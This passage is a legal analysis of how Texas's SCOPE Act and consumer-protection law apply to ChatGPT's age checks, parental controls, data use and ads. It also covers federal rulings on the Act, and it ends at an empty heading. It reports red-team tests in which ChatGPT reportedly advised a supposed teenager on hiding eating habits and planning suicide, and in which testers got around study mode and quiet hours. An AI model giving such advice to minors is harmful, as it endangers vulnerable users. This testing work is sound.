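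Texas's allegation that paying ChatGPT users register their age helps OpenAI on the SCOPE Act count, because section 509.051 requires users to do so. Texas also complains that nobody checks the age they give, but only section 509.057 could support that complaint, and it does not cover a general-purpose chatbot.

Texas may read the Act differently. When it sued Discord in May 2026, it asked the court to make the chat platform introduce age verification "pursuant to" the SCOPE Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations*. Discord is not a pornography site, though it has age-restricted channels. The state could argue that registration is pointless if a child can type any birth date. That is a fair criticism of the law, but a court is unlikely to treat registration and verification as the same thing, because the legislature required them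 in separate sections.

OpenAI seems to comply with the rule on changing a registered age. The help page says that users can see their age category in their settings but cannot edit their date of birth there, and an identity check by Persona would probably count as a commercially reasonable review. But the page also says that an account leaves ChatGPT for Teens if "ChatGPT determines that you are 18 or older." If this means that the software can move a user who registered as 15 out of ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI would be treating a known minor as an adult based on an estimate, which the Act does not allow before the user turns 18. The sentence may refer only to users whom the software had placed in ChatGPT for Teens, which Texas could easily check.

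### Does a prediction make someone a known minor?

Section 509.051(d) lists when a minor "is considered to be" a known minor. The list covers registration and action by a parent, but not an estimate by the provider's software.

OpenAI would argue that the list is complete. When a legislature lists the ways something can happen, courts often infer that it meant to exclude any others. Everything on this list also requires the minor or someone responsible for her to come forward. That gives companies a clear rule and spares them from working out which users sound young.

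Texas would have a good argument that the list in section 509.051(d) is not complete, because the section does not say "only if." The phrase "is considered to be" usually means that the law treats a provider as knowing something even if it may not. A father's message, for instance, makes his daughter a known minor even if the company doubts him. Such a rule adds to the cases in which a provider actually knows that a user is a minor. If the list were complete, the definition of a known minor in section 509.001(4), someone the provider "knows to be a minor," would also be redundant.

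Texas can make an even better argument from Persona's checks. Suppose a girl registers as 19, is moved to the teen version after an age prediction, and tries to get out by uploading her passport, which shows that she is 15. Persona may then send OpenAI her date of birth. She has not registered as a minor, and no parent has contacted OpenAI. It would be absurd to say OpenAI does not know her age, so the list is probably incomplete.

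But even if other kinds of knowledge count, an estimate of a user's age may not count as knowledge. Under section 509.051(e), a provider is considered to have "actual knowledge" of a known minor's age, which suggests a high standard. Lawyers normally distinguish actual knowledge from what someone merely ought to have known. The Act also lacks the "should have known" language of the original bill.

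OpenAI's own description of the system also helps the company here, because users can be placed in the safer version without being known minors. The help page says that a flagged account "may" belong to someone under 18, and OpenAI defaults to the safer version when it is unsure of a user's age. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written by Torney and Radesky for Common Sense Media, describes a mode that starts when ChatGPT "knows (or suspects)" that a user is a teenager.

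Texas could reply that knowledge does not require certainty, since the Act accepts a birth date typed into a form as knowledge even though it can be false. OpenAI also acts on its age predictions by changing what the chatbot will say to a user and removing her ads. Texas could argue that a company cannot treat someone as a child for its own purposes and then deny knowing that she is one when the law requires it to do more.

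This argument is weaker than it sounds, because people often take precautions against things they do not know to be true. A shop assistant who asks a young-looking customer for ID does not know that he is under age. But OpenAI's system presumably rates some accounts as much more likely than others to belong to minors. A court might well find that OpenAI knew a user was a minor if the software put the chance at 99% and she mentioned ninth grade in her chats every week, but it should not if the score was 55%. The state would need OpenAI's internal scores to make this case, and the judge would have to choose a cutoff because the Act does not set one.

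A ruling that age predictions count as knowledge would also give companies a reason not to look for minors, because a company that never tried to detect them would have fewer duties than OpenAI, which did try. Texas could answer that courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. It might add that OpenAI doesn't find out for certain either, because it invites flagged users to verify their age but lets them keep using ChatGPT if they don't. OpenAI would say that the alternative is to demand a face scan or passport from every adult the software has wrongly flagged.

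If OpenAI learns after registration that a user is a minor, section 509.051(e) requires it to treat her as a known minor for the whole chapter. The limits on data and purchases in section 509.052 should therefore apply to her account, although that section covers a provider that "enters into an agreement with a known minor," and a girl who registered as 19 was not a known minor when she accepted the terms. Reading the section strictly enough to exclude her would also make a parent's notice almost useless. OpenAI could still use the wording to argue that the duty starts only when it learns her age, so it is not liable for the earlier months.

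On balance, a prediction alone probably does not make someone a known minor, and a very confident one backed by other evidence might.

### Three 15-year-olds

Suppose the Act covers ChatGPT, and three 15-year-olds in Texas use it. Ana never logs in. Becca opens an account and gives her real age. Carla opens an account and says she is 19, but a few weeks later the software predicts that she is under 18.

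| | Ana, logged out | Becca, registered as 15 | Carla, registered as 19 but predicted to be under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must OpenAI ask her age? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must it verify her answer? | No | No | No |
| Does OpenAI put her in ChatGPT for Teens? | Not by age prediction, which works on accounts | Yes, at once | Yes, after the prediction |
| Is she a known minor? | Almost certainly not | Yes, until she turns 18 | Probably not on the prediction alone |
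| Do the known-minor duties apply? | No | Yes | Only if OpenAI knows her age |

Ana, who uses ChatGPT without an account, best fits Texas's claim that it has no gatekeeping, but the Act does the least for her. If she tells the chatbot that she is 15, OpenAI has no account in which to record her age and may not recognise her the next day. If her mother wrote to the company, that notice would be enough under section 509.051(d) to make Ana a known minor. OpenAI would then owe duties to someone it could not find among its logged-out visitors, though a court would presumably not penalise it for failing to carry out duties it could not perform.

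Becca is entitled to every protection the Act gives a known minor. Whether OpenAI provides them all is a separate question from whether it checks her age. Of the three, she helps Texas's case most, because OpenAI cannot claim it didn't know she was a minor.

If Carla ignores the email about her age, she stays in the teen version, whose protections OpenAI chose to provide and the Act may not require. If she takes a selfie and Persona wrongly concludes that she is an adult, she returns to the adult version and age prediction stops. OpenAI then has more reason than before to believe that she is an adult. If she uploads an ID that shows her real birth date, she very likely becomes a known minor. She also becomes one if her father tells OpenAI that she is 15.

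If the software had missed Carla, as it reportedly missed about 12% of minors at one point, she would never have left the adult version, and OpenAI would not have broken either of the Act's age rules.

### Weak age checks under the DTPA

Under its first count, Texas can challenge OpenAI's age checks without showing that the SCOPE Act requires better ones. The DTPA does not generally require companies to verify ages, but a company that says its product protects teenagers may be misleading people if it cannot tell which users are teenagers.

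The DTPA's general prohibition, however, covers false, misleading or deceptive acts and, unlike Florida's, does not mention unfairness. A lack of adequate age checks may be careless or unfair, but Texas's lawyers have to connect it to something OpenAI said or concealed.

Texas seems to have material to support this. According to Hetzscholdt, the petition reproduces a claim that ChatGPT was built with safety in mind and an advertisement that presents protections for teenagers as built into the product. OpenAI makes similar statements on its website, where the August announcement says that for teen users "protections are part of the default experience." That is true of Becca, but not of a teenager who registers as an adult and whom the software fails to identify as a minor, and probably not of Ana either. A parent who read the advertisement might reasonably think that it covered all of them.

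Law360's *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026) warns that publicly calling a technology "safe" could create liability under the DTPA, even if the company meant only to describe its priorities. Unlike a private plaintiff, the attorney general does not have to prove that any particular consumer relied on the statement.

Texas could also rely on OpenAI's omissions. The DTPA's list of deceptive practices includes withholding information that the seller knew at the time in order to induce a transaction. If OpenAI knew that its system was passing 12% of minors as adults while it advertised built-in protections, a jury might think it should have told parents. A newspaper's account of that figure would probably not be enough in court. Texas would want the internal documents behind it, and would have to match their dates to those of the advertisements.

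OpenAI would mainly argue that it disclosed the limits of its protections. It has said publicly that age prediction is imperfect and that it is still working to counter attempts to get around its safeguards. It usually describes the protections as reducing exposure to harmful content, and does not promise to prevent it. "Built with safety in mind" may also be too vague to be false. But a caveat on a help page is a weak defence if the advertisement parents saw had none, and the help page does not indicate how often the system fails.

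OpenAI could make the more technical objection that the free version isn't a service under the DTPA, which defines services as those "purchased or leased." Neither Ana nor her parents have paid for anything. Texas would reply that the general prohibition covers trade and commerce, which the DTPA defines to include advertising and distributing anything of value.

Some of the evidence against OpenAI has little to do with age checks. TechCentral.ie reports that researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a teenager and reportedly got advice from ChatGPT on hiding eating habits and planning suicide. Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for teenagers in the weeks before Texas sued. If the protections fail for users OpenAI has correctly identified as minors, better age verification would not make the advertising true.

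Texas used much the same approach against Discord. According to PPC Land's *Texas sues Discord for deceiving parents and exposing children to predators*, the platform has age-restricted channels but no way to validate the birth dates people enter, so a child who gives a false one can open them all. By calling the channels "age-restricted", Discord arguably makes a promise it does not keep. OpenAI's statements about teenagers are longer and more hedged, which makes them somewhat harder to attack. If their only fault is that they mislead parents, OpenAI could fix that by rewriting them, without checking any more users' ages.

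## Parental tools and proof of parenthood

Becca, the 15-year-old who gives her real age when she opens a ChatGPT account, is a known minor from the start. If the SCOPE Act covers ChatGPT, OpenAI therefore has duties to her parents too. Texas has stronger evidence here than on age checks, because OpenAI's own instructions for linking a parent to a teenager require no proof that the adult is the parent.

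### What the Act gives parents

Section 509.101 requires a provider to use a "commercially reasonable method" to verify the identity of anyone who wants to "perform an action" on its service as a minor's parent or guardian, and that person's relationship to the child. The provider must also have a process that allows people it has verified to act as verified parents. If the child is in state care, section 509.104 lets the Department of Family and Protective Services choose a caregiver or one of its own staff to fill the parent's role.

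If Becca's mother passes the check, section 509.054 entitles her to tools for supervising Becca's use of ChatGPT. The tools must let her control Becca's privacy and account settings, monitor and limit Becca's time on the service, and change the default limits in section 509.052, which apply to Becca unless a verified parent decides otherwise.

Under those limits, OpenAI may collect only the personal information it reasonably needs to provide ChatGPT, and may use that information only for the purpose for which it was collected. It may not let Becca buy anything or make other financial transactions through the service. It may not share, disclose or sell her information, collect her precise location or show her targeted advertising, although in 2025 a federal judge blocked Texas from enforcing the advertising rule. If Becca's mother lifts the ban on purchases, OpenAI must give her a way to restrict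 them.

Section 509.103 also lets a verified parent ask to review and download any personal information the company holds about the child, or ask the company to delete it. The company must offer a way to make these requests on the service.

### What Texas alleges

According to Bot Mutiny, Texas alleges that OpenAI and the other defendants "do not request, nor verify, any information" about a supposed parent's identity or relationship to a known minor. Texas also alleges that they withhold tools the Act guarantees to verified parents, such as a way to restrict the sharing or sale of a child's data.

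The example of sharing and selling is odd because the Act bans sharing a child's data unless a verified parent allows it, rather than leaving parents to switch sharing off. The Texas Attorney General described the rule similarly when announcing the investigation of Character.AI in 2024. Evidence that OpenAI shares known minors' data at all would therefore help the state more than evidence of a missing switch. But the tools must also let a parent control privacy settings, so a missing switch could still be a violation.

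In a press release quoted by Klibanoff, Paxton's office made the stronger claim that ChatGPT collects minors' data "with no parental oversight." That is an overstatement, since OpenAI has offered parental controls since September 2025. The petition's allegations are more precise and harder to dismiss.

### How the controls work

OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes the controls as of December 1, 2026. The version online in September, before the lawsuit, gives the same defaults for sensitive content and model training, so the main settings probably changed little in between.

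To link accounts, a parent enters the teenager's phone number or email address, and the teenager accepts the invitation through a link in a message. The teenager can also invite the parent. None of the published steps involves an identity document or a question about how the two people are related, so a teenager could apparently invite an older cousin, and perhaps even a second account of her own. A teenager can link to only one parent at a time, so if her parents are divorced, only one of them gets the tools, although the Act would let both become verified parents.

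While the accounts are linked, the parent can turn off these features, all of which are normally on by default:

- use of the teenager's conversations to improve OpenAI's models
- saved memories, which ChatGPT uses to personalise its answers
- voice conversations and image generation
- Health, which can connect to health data
- web access for ChatGPT Work, a version of ChatGPT that can run code and use a browser

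The parent can also have new chats start in study mode, in which ChatGPT coaches a student through homework. Quiet hours block ChatGPT completely, and the parent can schedule several periods of them. The teenager cannot change any of these settings. A parent may also be able to turn off "Reduce sensitive content," a safeguard against things like graphic material and romantic role-play. OpenAI says other teen protections stay on in that case.

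OpenAI also alerts parents by email, text or push notification after trained reviewers confirm that a conversation raises a serious concern about self-harm or disordered eating. It also notifies parents if it permanently closes the teenager's account over conversations about violence. OpenAI was still rolling out alerts for temporary suspensions and for conversations that ChatGPT ends over a threat of violence.

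The alerts briefly describe the type of concern but do not include the conversation. A linked parent cannot see the teenager's chats, chat history or live activity, and OpenAI says its support staff cannot provide a transcript either.

Either person can unlink the accounts at any time. If Becca does it, OpenAI notifies her mother, who then loses the settings and the alerts. The link also ends when ChatGPT identifies the user as 18 or older. If it does so wrongly, her mother loses tools that the Act guarantees until Becca turns 18.

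### Advertising, purchases and data

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026, on its free plan and a cheap subscription called Go. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says the company does not show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18, from either the age on the account or age prediction. OpenAI's comparison sheet, *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, says only that teenagers do not "currently" see ads.

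The best outside evidence comes from Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, the assessment that rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" in the weeks before Texas sued. Its testers found no ads on free accounts they registered to 13-year-olds. However, the setting for personalised ads was on when they created teen accounts, and they found no commitment in OpenAI's legal documents to keep ads away from teenagers. Neither the setting nor the missing commitment violates the Act, which is about the ads a known minor actually sees.

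The Act also requires a reasonable effort to stop advertisers from targeting known minors with products that are illegal for them. OpenAI seems safe here too, because it shows teenagers no ads and bans alcohol, tobacco and gambling ads for everyone, according to its *Ad policies* (2026).

Purchases look like more of a problem. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens* says the teen version is available on both free and paid plans. Common Sense Media ran some of its tests on paid Plus accounts that were registered to 17-year-olds and had no linked parent. A subscription is a purchase, and section 509.052 makes no exception for the company's own product. OpenAI could reply that teens usually subscribe with a parent's card, or that a subscription bought through a phone's app store is not a purchase "through" ChatGPT. The first reply would not cover a 17-year-old who uses her own debit card, and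 the second would not cover subscriptions bought on OpenAI's website.

Teenagers may also have been able to buy other companies' products. *Instant Checkout in ChatGPT*, an undated page from the payment service Link, says Americans could buy from certain sellers inside ChatGPT and that "the only requirement is that you are logged in." It is unclear whether the feature still worked in October 2026, or whether OpenAI ever blocked it on teen accounts. Common Sense Media's testers saw frequent product recommendations on teen accounts, with photos, prices and links, though buying from a shop's own website after following a link probably doesn't count as a purchase through ChatGPT.

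OpenAI says that it never sells user data to advertisers or shows them anyone's conversations, and that they receive only totals such as views and clicks. But the Act also bans sharing data without payment. Common Sense Media points out that OpenAI's privacy policy allows it to share limited information with marketing partners, partly through cookies, to promote its own products elsewhere. The testers also found "marketing measurement" switched on by default in the teen accounts they created. If information about any known minor in Texas reached those partners, it would be no defence that OpenAI does not sell data.

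The last of these practices is training models on teenagers' conversations, which OpenAI does unless the teenager or a linked parent turns it off. Texas could argue that OpenAI collects Becca's question about photosynthesis in order to answer it, so using it to train a future model would be a second purpose, which the Act forbids without a verified parent's permission. OpenAI would say that it also collects conversations to improve ChatGPT, and that it tells users so. But the rule limits very little if a company can meet it just by announcing a broad purpose in advance.

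OpenAI has a better answer if it strips out identifying details first, because the Act's definition of personal information excludes "deidentified information." According to Common Sense Media, OpenAI has described software that filters names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details from its data. The testers could not tell whether OpenAI has committed to using the filter on users' conversations. Even if it does, filtering out a name may not be enough when a teenager has described her school, team and family.

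### The duties one by one

The table assumes that the Act covers ChatGPT and that the user is a known minor. It relies on OpenAI's published pages and on independent tests, so evidence from the lawsuit could change several answers.

| Duty | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the parent's identity, 509.101(a)(1) | Not met | Linking takes only an invitation by phone or email |
| Verify the relationship, 509.101(a)(2) | Not met | OpenAI describes no check beyond the other person's acceptance |
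| Let verified parents take part, 509.101(b) | Not met | Adults can link accounts, but there is no published way to become verified |
| Control of privacy and account settings, 509.054(b)(1) | Partly met | Parents control selected settings, and the teenager can unlink |
| Power to change the default limits, 509.054(b)(2) | Partly met | There is a switch for model training, but none listed for purchases, sharing, location or ads |
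| Restricting purchases after allowing them, 509.054(b)(3) | Unclear | The duty applies only if a parent lifts the ban, and OpenAI lists no purchase setting |
| Monitoring and limiting time, 509.054(b)(4) | Partly met | Quiet hours limit use, but OpenAI describes no record of time spent |
| Collecting only necessary data, 509.052(1)(A) | Unclear | It depends on whether ChatGPT reasonably needs things like memories and health data |
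| Using data only for its original purpose, 509.052(1)(B) | Unclear | Training on teenagers' chats is on by default and may be a separate purpose |
| No purchases, 509.052(2)(A) | Not met | Accounts registered to minors can have paid plans with no linked parent |
| No sharing or selling of data, 509.052(2)(B) | Unclear | OpenAI denies selling data but shares some with marketing partners |
| No precise location, 509.052(2)(C) | Unclear | OpenAI says advertisers never receive it, which does not settle whether OpenAI collects it |
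| No targeted advertising, 509.052(2)(D) | Met | OpenAI shows no ads to accounts it identifies as under 18 |
| Access to the child's data, 509.103(a)(1) | Not met | OpenAI refuses parents access to chats |
| Deletion of the child's data, 509.103(a)(2) | Unclear | Turning Health off deletes synced health data, but the parental controls offer nothing similar for chats |

The main weakness in the settings OpenAI does offer is that a child can unlink her account from her parent's whenever she likes. The Act requires the tools to let a verified parent "control" the child's settings, and it is hard to call this control if the child can end it. OpenAI could argue that preventing unlinking would achieve little because, as Consumer Reports noted when the controls were new, a teenager can get around them by opening another account with a different email address or by using ChatGPT without logging in.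 That is a reasonable argument about how to design a product for 17-year-olds, but the text of the Act gives it little support.

The Act's rule on time covers both limiting and monitoring use. Quiet hours mostly let a parent limit use, because a mother who wants to allow only one hour a day can block the other 23. She cannot let Becca use that hour whenever she has homework, but the Act doesn't clearly require that. For monitoring, OpenAI's help page describes no report of how long a teenager has spent on ChatGPT, and it says parents cannot see real-time activity. OpenAI could add a weekly total without showing parents any conversations.

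### Can a parent ask for the chats?

Section 509.103 may be the hardest part of the Act to reconcile with ChatGPT as it works now. It covers "any personal identifying information associated with the minor," and Becca's saved chats are linked to her account. On a plain reading, her mother, once verified, could ask to download all of them, which OpenAI tells parents they cannot do.

OpenAI could argue that the section covers records such as names and email addresses, not what people write to a chatbot. The Act's definition of personal information is probably too broad for that argument, since it expressly includes "sensitive information." The company could also point out that the section lets a parent "submit a request" but never requires the provider to grant it. But the right would be almost useless if providers could ignore requests, so a court would probably find an implied duty to respond.

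The published accounts of the Texas petition do not mention a claim about parents' access to their children's chats. Florida, which sued under more general laws, alleged that "in no event can a parent request access" to what a child has told ChatGPT, according to ABC 17 News. Texas could make the same complaint under a specific statute.

This would not obviously make teenagers safer. A girl who has asked ChatGPT whether her father's behaviour counts as abuse has a good reason to keep that conversation from him, and the Act has no exception for her. The case is realistic enough that Common Sense Media included a similar one in its tests, about a suicidal 14-year-old who lives with an abusive father. Teenagers who expected their parents to read everything might also stop asking about sex, drugs or depression, or ask on an account their parents don't know about. OpenAI's refusal to hand over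 transcripts is defensible, but the legislature seems to have chosen a different policy.

The more a parent can see, the more it matters that the person asking really is the parent.

### What would prove that someone is a parent

The Texas Legislature did not define "commercially reasonable." Elsewhere in the Business and Commerce Code, a lender selling a borrower's repossessed property can show that the sale was "commercially reasonable" by following the normal practices of dealers in that kind of property. By analogy, a court might ask how other online services check parents. That comparison would help OpenAI, because large social networks also tend to link parents and teenagers by invitation. However, Texas argued in 2024 that one such tool, TikTok's Family Pairing feature, was inadequate, according to The Express Tribune's *Texas AG sues TikTok for allegedly violating child safety law*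 (2024). A court may also be unwilling to let an industry set the standard if none of its members checks anything.

A court could instead ask what a company can do at a reasonable cost. Federal rules offer some guidance. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires many websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission accepts proof including a signed form, a card payment, a video call with trained staff and a check of an identity document. These methods are familiar, and companies can buy them from contractors. But most of them show only that an adult has responded, so a neighbour with a credit card would pass as the child's parent.

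The SCOPE Act seems to require more than that, because it lists the person's identity and their relationship to the minor separately. Identity is easier to verify. OpenAI already uses Persona, an identity-checking company, for adults who want to leave the teen version, so it would struggle to explain why it could not use the same process for parents.

Proving that an adult is a child's parent or guardian is much harder. A driving licence does not list the holder's children, and American companies have no general register of families to consult. A birth certificate usually names the parents, but it does not show who has custody now, and the mother's surname may have changed since the birth. A guardian might have a court order, but a grandmother who has raised a child informally may have no document to prove her role.

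OpenAI could combine several weaker pieces of evidence. It might ask Becca's mother to pass Persona's check and sign a statement that she is Becca's parent, and then ask Becca to confirm it. A dishonest adult could still get through with Becca's help, but he would have to put his real name to a false statement. A court might well find this commercially reasonable for a service that many families use for free.

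The court may never have to decide how much proof is enough, because Texas alleges that OpenAI asks for none. OpenAI's best answer is probably that the invitation itself verifies parenthood, since the sender has to know the other person's phone number or email address, and few teenagers would accept a stranger as a parent. This is some evidence that the two people know each other, but almost none of who the sender is. It is also weakest in the cases that matter, because a teenager who wants to avoid supervision has reason to pick a lenient "parent."

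### The cost of stricter proof

If every parent had to upload an ID and a child's birth certificate, OpenAI or a contractor would hold a collection of documents that would attract identity thieves. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that hackers may have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users through an outside customer-service company. Section 509.101 does not limit how long a company may keep a parent's documents or what else it may do with them, and the limits in section 509.052 protect only the child's information. OpenAI could choose to have parents' documents deleted within days, as it says Persona does with those of adults who verify their age, but the SCOPE Act would not require it to.

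Stricter proof would also discourage parents from using the controls. Torney and Radesky write that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. Some parents who would text their daughter would give up if the next screen asked for a passport. Undocumented immigrants might be especially reluctant. A strict reading of section 509.101 could therefore leave fewer teenagers with any supervision than OpenAI's loose system does now.

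It would be sensible to require stronger proof of parenthood for controls that could do more harm. An email invitation may be enough to let someone set quiet hours for a teenager, but someone who wants to turn off a safeguard or download a year of private conversations should have to prove much more. The Act requires verification of "each person" who wants to act as a parent, so OpenAI could not skip it for low-risk settings. But the Act's wording would allow a court to decide that what counts as a reasonable method depends on what the person wants to do.

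### Tools for unverified parents

OpenAI could argue that it meets section 509.054 without verifying anyone. It gives its tools to every adult who links an account, including any parent who would have passed a verification check, and the section does not forbid giving them to other people.

If OpenAI verifies nobody, it cannot have given tools to verified parents. The company would be unlikely to succeed if it argued that it therefore owes tools to nobody. Section 509.101 separately requires a process for verified parents to take part, and that argument would reward OpenAI for ignoring it.

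For most families, OpenAI's failure to verify parenthood makes no practical difference. Becca's mother can block ChatGPT at night whether or not OpenAI has seen her driver's license. A judge might treat the tools as broadly adequate and the lack of verification as a separate violation. Texas would still win on section 509.101, but it would have a harder time arguing that honest parents had lost much.

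The lack of verification also hurts OpenAI, because only a verified parent can lift the default limits. If a mother with a linked account leaves model training on or pays for a subscription on her daughter's account, her agreement does not count under section 509.052. Until OpenAI verifies parents, it has to apply all those limits to every known minor in Texas.

Even the alerts could violate the SCOPE Act. An alert tells the linked adult that a particular teenager may be suicidal or have an eating disorder, and section 509.052 forbids OpenAI to disclose a known minor's personal information without a verified parent's permission. The exceptions in section 509.059 cover police investigations, crime, spam, security and harmful material, and a warning about self-harm doesn't fit neatly into any of them. Texas is very unlikely to sue a company for warning parents, and a judge would try hard to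 avoid penalizing one for it. But the linked adult could be a controlling older boyfriend, which is a good reason for the legislature to want companies to check that the adult is really a parent.

### How well the controls work

Common Sense Media helped advise OpenAI on the controls when they were new, according to Consumer Reports. A year before the lawsuit, Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers overall, in an assessment that also covered the Sora video app. A month later it rated the chatbot's mental health support an "Unacceptable Risk." The 2026 assessment combines the two subjects, so its worse overall rating does not by itself show that ChatGPT has become more dangerous.

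For the new assessment, Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT. Testers sent about half in July and August 2026, before ChatGPT for Teens launched, and the rest between August 25 and September 28. They used accounts registered to 13- and 17-year-olds, and some accounts were linked to a parent.

Testers created more than a dozen new free accounts, linked each one to a parent, and wrote as teenagers in crisis. The four characters were a suicidal 14-year-old, a 13-year-old who cut herself, and two girls with eating disorders. None of the conversations led to an alert, although they were explicit about the crisis from the start and lasted from under five minutes to an hour.

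Parents received four alerts during the main tests, which lasted weeks. Before the launch, one account produced two alerts, which arrived three hours and three days after the first message that should have caused concern. After the launch, another account produced two within an hour of the testing on those topics, but neither gave the time of the conversation. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend more on a long history of worrying conversations than on how serious any one of them is.

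When OpenAI reviewed a draft, it replied that two accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out, and it has since added the delay to its help page. Common Sense Media then found that some of its test accounts had passed the three-hour mark and others had not. It stood by its conclusion but did not say how many accounts were in each group. Those counts matter because the lack of an alert in an account's first three hours only confirms the delay. OpenAI also did not start sending alerts about eating disorders until September 10, so any test of those two characters before that date could not have produced one. The experiment shows that a parent who links accounts in the middle of a crisis should not count on an alert that evening. The theory about long histories rests on just four alerts and is much less certain.

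ChatGPT's answers were better than the rating suggests. The chatbot refused explicit sexual role-play and generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for extreme dieting. But its responses to prompts about mental health changed in mixed ways. Psychiatrists judged that 201 of these prompts called for some kind of crisis help. The share of answers to those 201 prompts that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it, while the share that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen version may not have caused either change. The testers also did not measure how consistently different people scored the same answer.

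Most of this matters more to the first count than to the SCOPE Act claims. Section 509.054 does not require alerts, so an alert that never arrives would not violate it, though it could make OpenAI's advertising misleading. The section does not require study hours either. Testers could leave study mode by deleting a short prefix from their message, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment they gave it.

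Teenagers who register as adults may never come under the controls. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, writing about locker combinations, middle-school homework and starting puberty. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the user was 13, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version. Texas could use these results to argue that OpenAI knows such users' ages, although a chatbot's reply may not count as the company's knowledge.

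The test results for quiet hours bear most directly on the Act, because it requires that parents be able to limit time. Quiet hours blocked ChatGPT as promised until a tester changed the device's time zone, which made the scheduled hours appear to be over. This is among the first workarounds a determined 15-year-old would try, though the Act doesn't require a control that she can never beat. Common Sense Media recommends that OpenAI enforce the schedule according to the parent's settings and ignore the time on the teenager's device.

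## What the federal courts have decided about the Act

Texas can sue OpenAI over parental tools and proof of parenthood because no federal court is known to have blocked those parts of the SCOPE Act. Two technology trade groups challenged the Act shortly before it took effect, as did a group of Texas students and their allies. A federal judge granted a small part of what the trade groups sought and more of what the students sought. In July 2026 an appeals court reversed most of his rulings, but it left in place the block on the duty to keep harmful content away from minors. That block may not protect OpenAI.

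These rulings all concern preliminary injunctions, which stop a state from enforcing a law while a case goes on. To get one, a challenger has to show that it will probably win. None of the rulings is a final judgment on whether any part of the Act is valid.

### The duty to filter content

Both lawsuits challenged section 509.053, the monitoring-and-filtering requirement. Providers must "develop and implement a strategy" to keep known minors from seeing sexual material that is harmful under the Penal Code, or anything that "promotes, glorifies, or facilitates" certain other harms. These include substance abuse, eating disorders, self-harm, suicide, bullying, harassment, stalking, and sexual abuse and exploitation, such as child pornography, trafficking and grooming.

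The strategy has seven compulsory parts. A provider must keep a list of the material it will block and use filtering software to block it. It must use hash-sharing, in which companies exchange digital fingerprints of known images and videos to recognise copies. It must keep a database of the misspellings and hashtags people use to get past filters, and have human reviewers check that the filters work. It must also tell users which categories it filters and let independent security researchers see its algorithm code, subject to an exception for trade secrets. Outside audits and industry partnerships are optional.

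Under Section 509.056(1), providers that use algorithms to suggest, promote or rank information for known minors must also make a commercially reasonable effort to stop those algorithms from interfering with the filtering.

The legislature plainly had posts and videos in mind. Digital fingerprints can catch a video that people upload repeatedly, but they are little use against an answer a model writes for one person. The forbidden categories fit ChatGPT much better. If the chatbot told a registered 15-year-old that he could safely mix kratom and Xanax, Texas could argue that the answer facilitated substance abuse. Section 509.053 matches Texas's objections to ChatGPT more closely than any other part of the Act. But the published accounts of the petition do not report a claim under it, and the federal rulings may be the reason.

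### The trade groups' case

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and NetChoice sued Paxton on July 30, 2024, asking the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas to block the entire Act. On August 30, two days before the Act took effect, Judge Robert Pitman blocked only sections 509.053 and 509.056(1).

Pitman agreed with the trade groups that the Act as a whole discriminates by content, because it covers services devoted to social speech and exempts those devoted to news or sports. Such laws face strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass. The state must prove that it has chosen the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling interest.

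That did not win the trade groups the whole case. Two months earlier, in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court had told judges that before striking down a law in all its applications, they must work out everything the law does, then weigh the unconstitutional applications against the constitutional ones. Pitman therefore went through the Act provision by provision, as Paxton had asked him to.

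The trade groups had said little about the limits on data and purchases, the parental tools or the duty to disclose how algorithms work. Pitman thought these provisions mostly regulated conduct, with little effect on speech. He saw a possible First Amendment objection to the parental tools, since a parent who limits a child's hours on social media also limits how much speech the child sees, but the trade groups had not developed that argument. He wrote that it "remains possible that each provision will fail under strict scrutiny."

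Texas seems to be using these provisions, among others, against OpenAI. Pitman found that two trade groups had failed to make a case against them, but he did not uphold them, so OpenAI could still try to make a better case.

He had no such doubts about section 509.053. He accepted that Texas has a compelling interest in keeping minors away from material that facilitates sexual abuse. But he reasoned that a post calling for looser drug laws might "promote" substance abuse, and a defence of physician-assisted suicide might "promote" suicide, and he saw no compelling interest in hiding either from a 17-year-old. He also found that Texas had not shown why it needed such elaborate compulsory measures when it could have given parents more information and better ways to supervise their children.

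Pitman also thought the requirement missed much of the content it was supposed to stop. Under the Act, he wrote, a teenager could read the philosopher Peter Singer's case for assisted suicide on Google Books but not watch his lectures on YouTube. Texas would presumably object to both if it considered the argument dangerous.

Pitman's other First Amendment concern was selective enforcement. The Act does not define "glorify," "grooming" or "substance abuse." Pitman asked whether *Othello* glorifies suicide, and pointed out that an attorney general could pursue posts about marijuana while ignoring posts about beer. Paxton argued that the companies could hardly call these words vague when their own content policies used them. Pitman answered that Facebook may know what it means by "glorify" but cannot know what Paxton or a Texas court will mean by it. In *Another Texas Online Censorship Law Partially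 Enjoined*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2024) called this response "withering." It is a good answer because a company does not owe the state a penalty for misapplying its own policy.

The last ground was Section 230, the federal law that bars treating an online service as the publisher of what other people provide. Paxton argued that the Act punishes companies for failing to follow a procedure, whatever their users post. Pitman considered a hypothetical Texas law that said "Social media websites must remove defamatory content." On Paxton's theory, the state could enforce that law because a company would be liable only for disobeying it, and Section 230 would have no effect.

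CCIA's statement on the ruling, *Federal Judge Temporarily Blocks Texas Mandate for Monitoring and Filtering Internet Content* (2024), said the judge had "in large part blocked" the law. He blocked its most burdensome duty, but most of its sections took effect on schedule.

### The students' case

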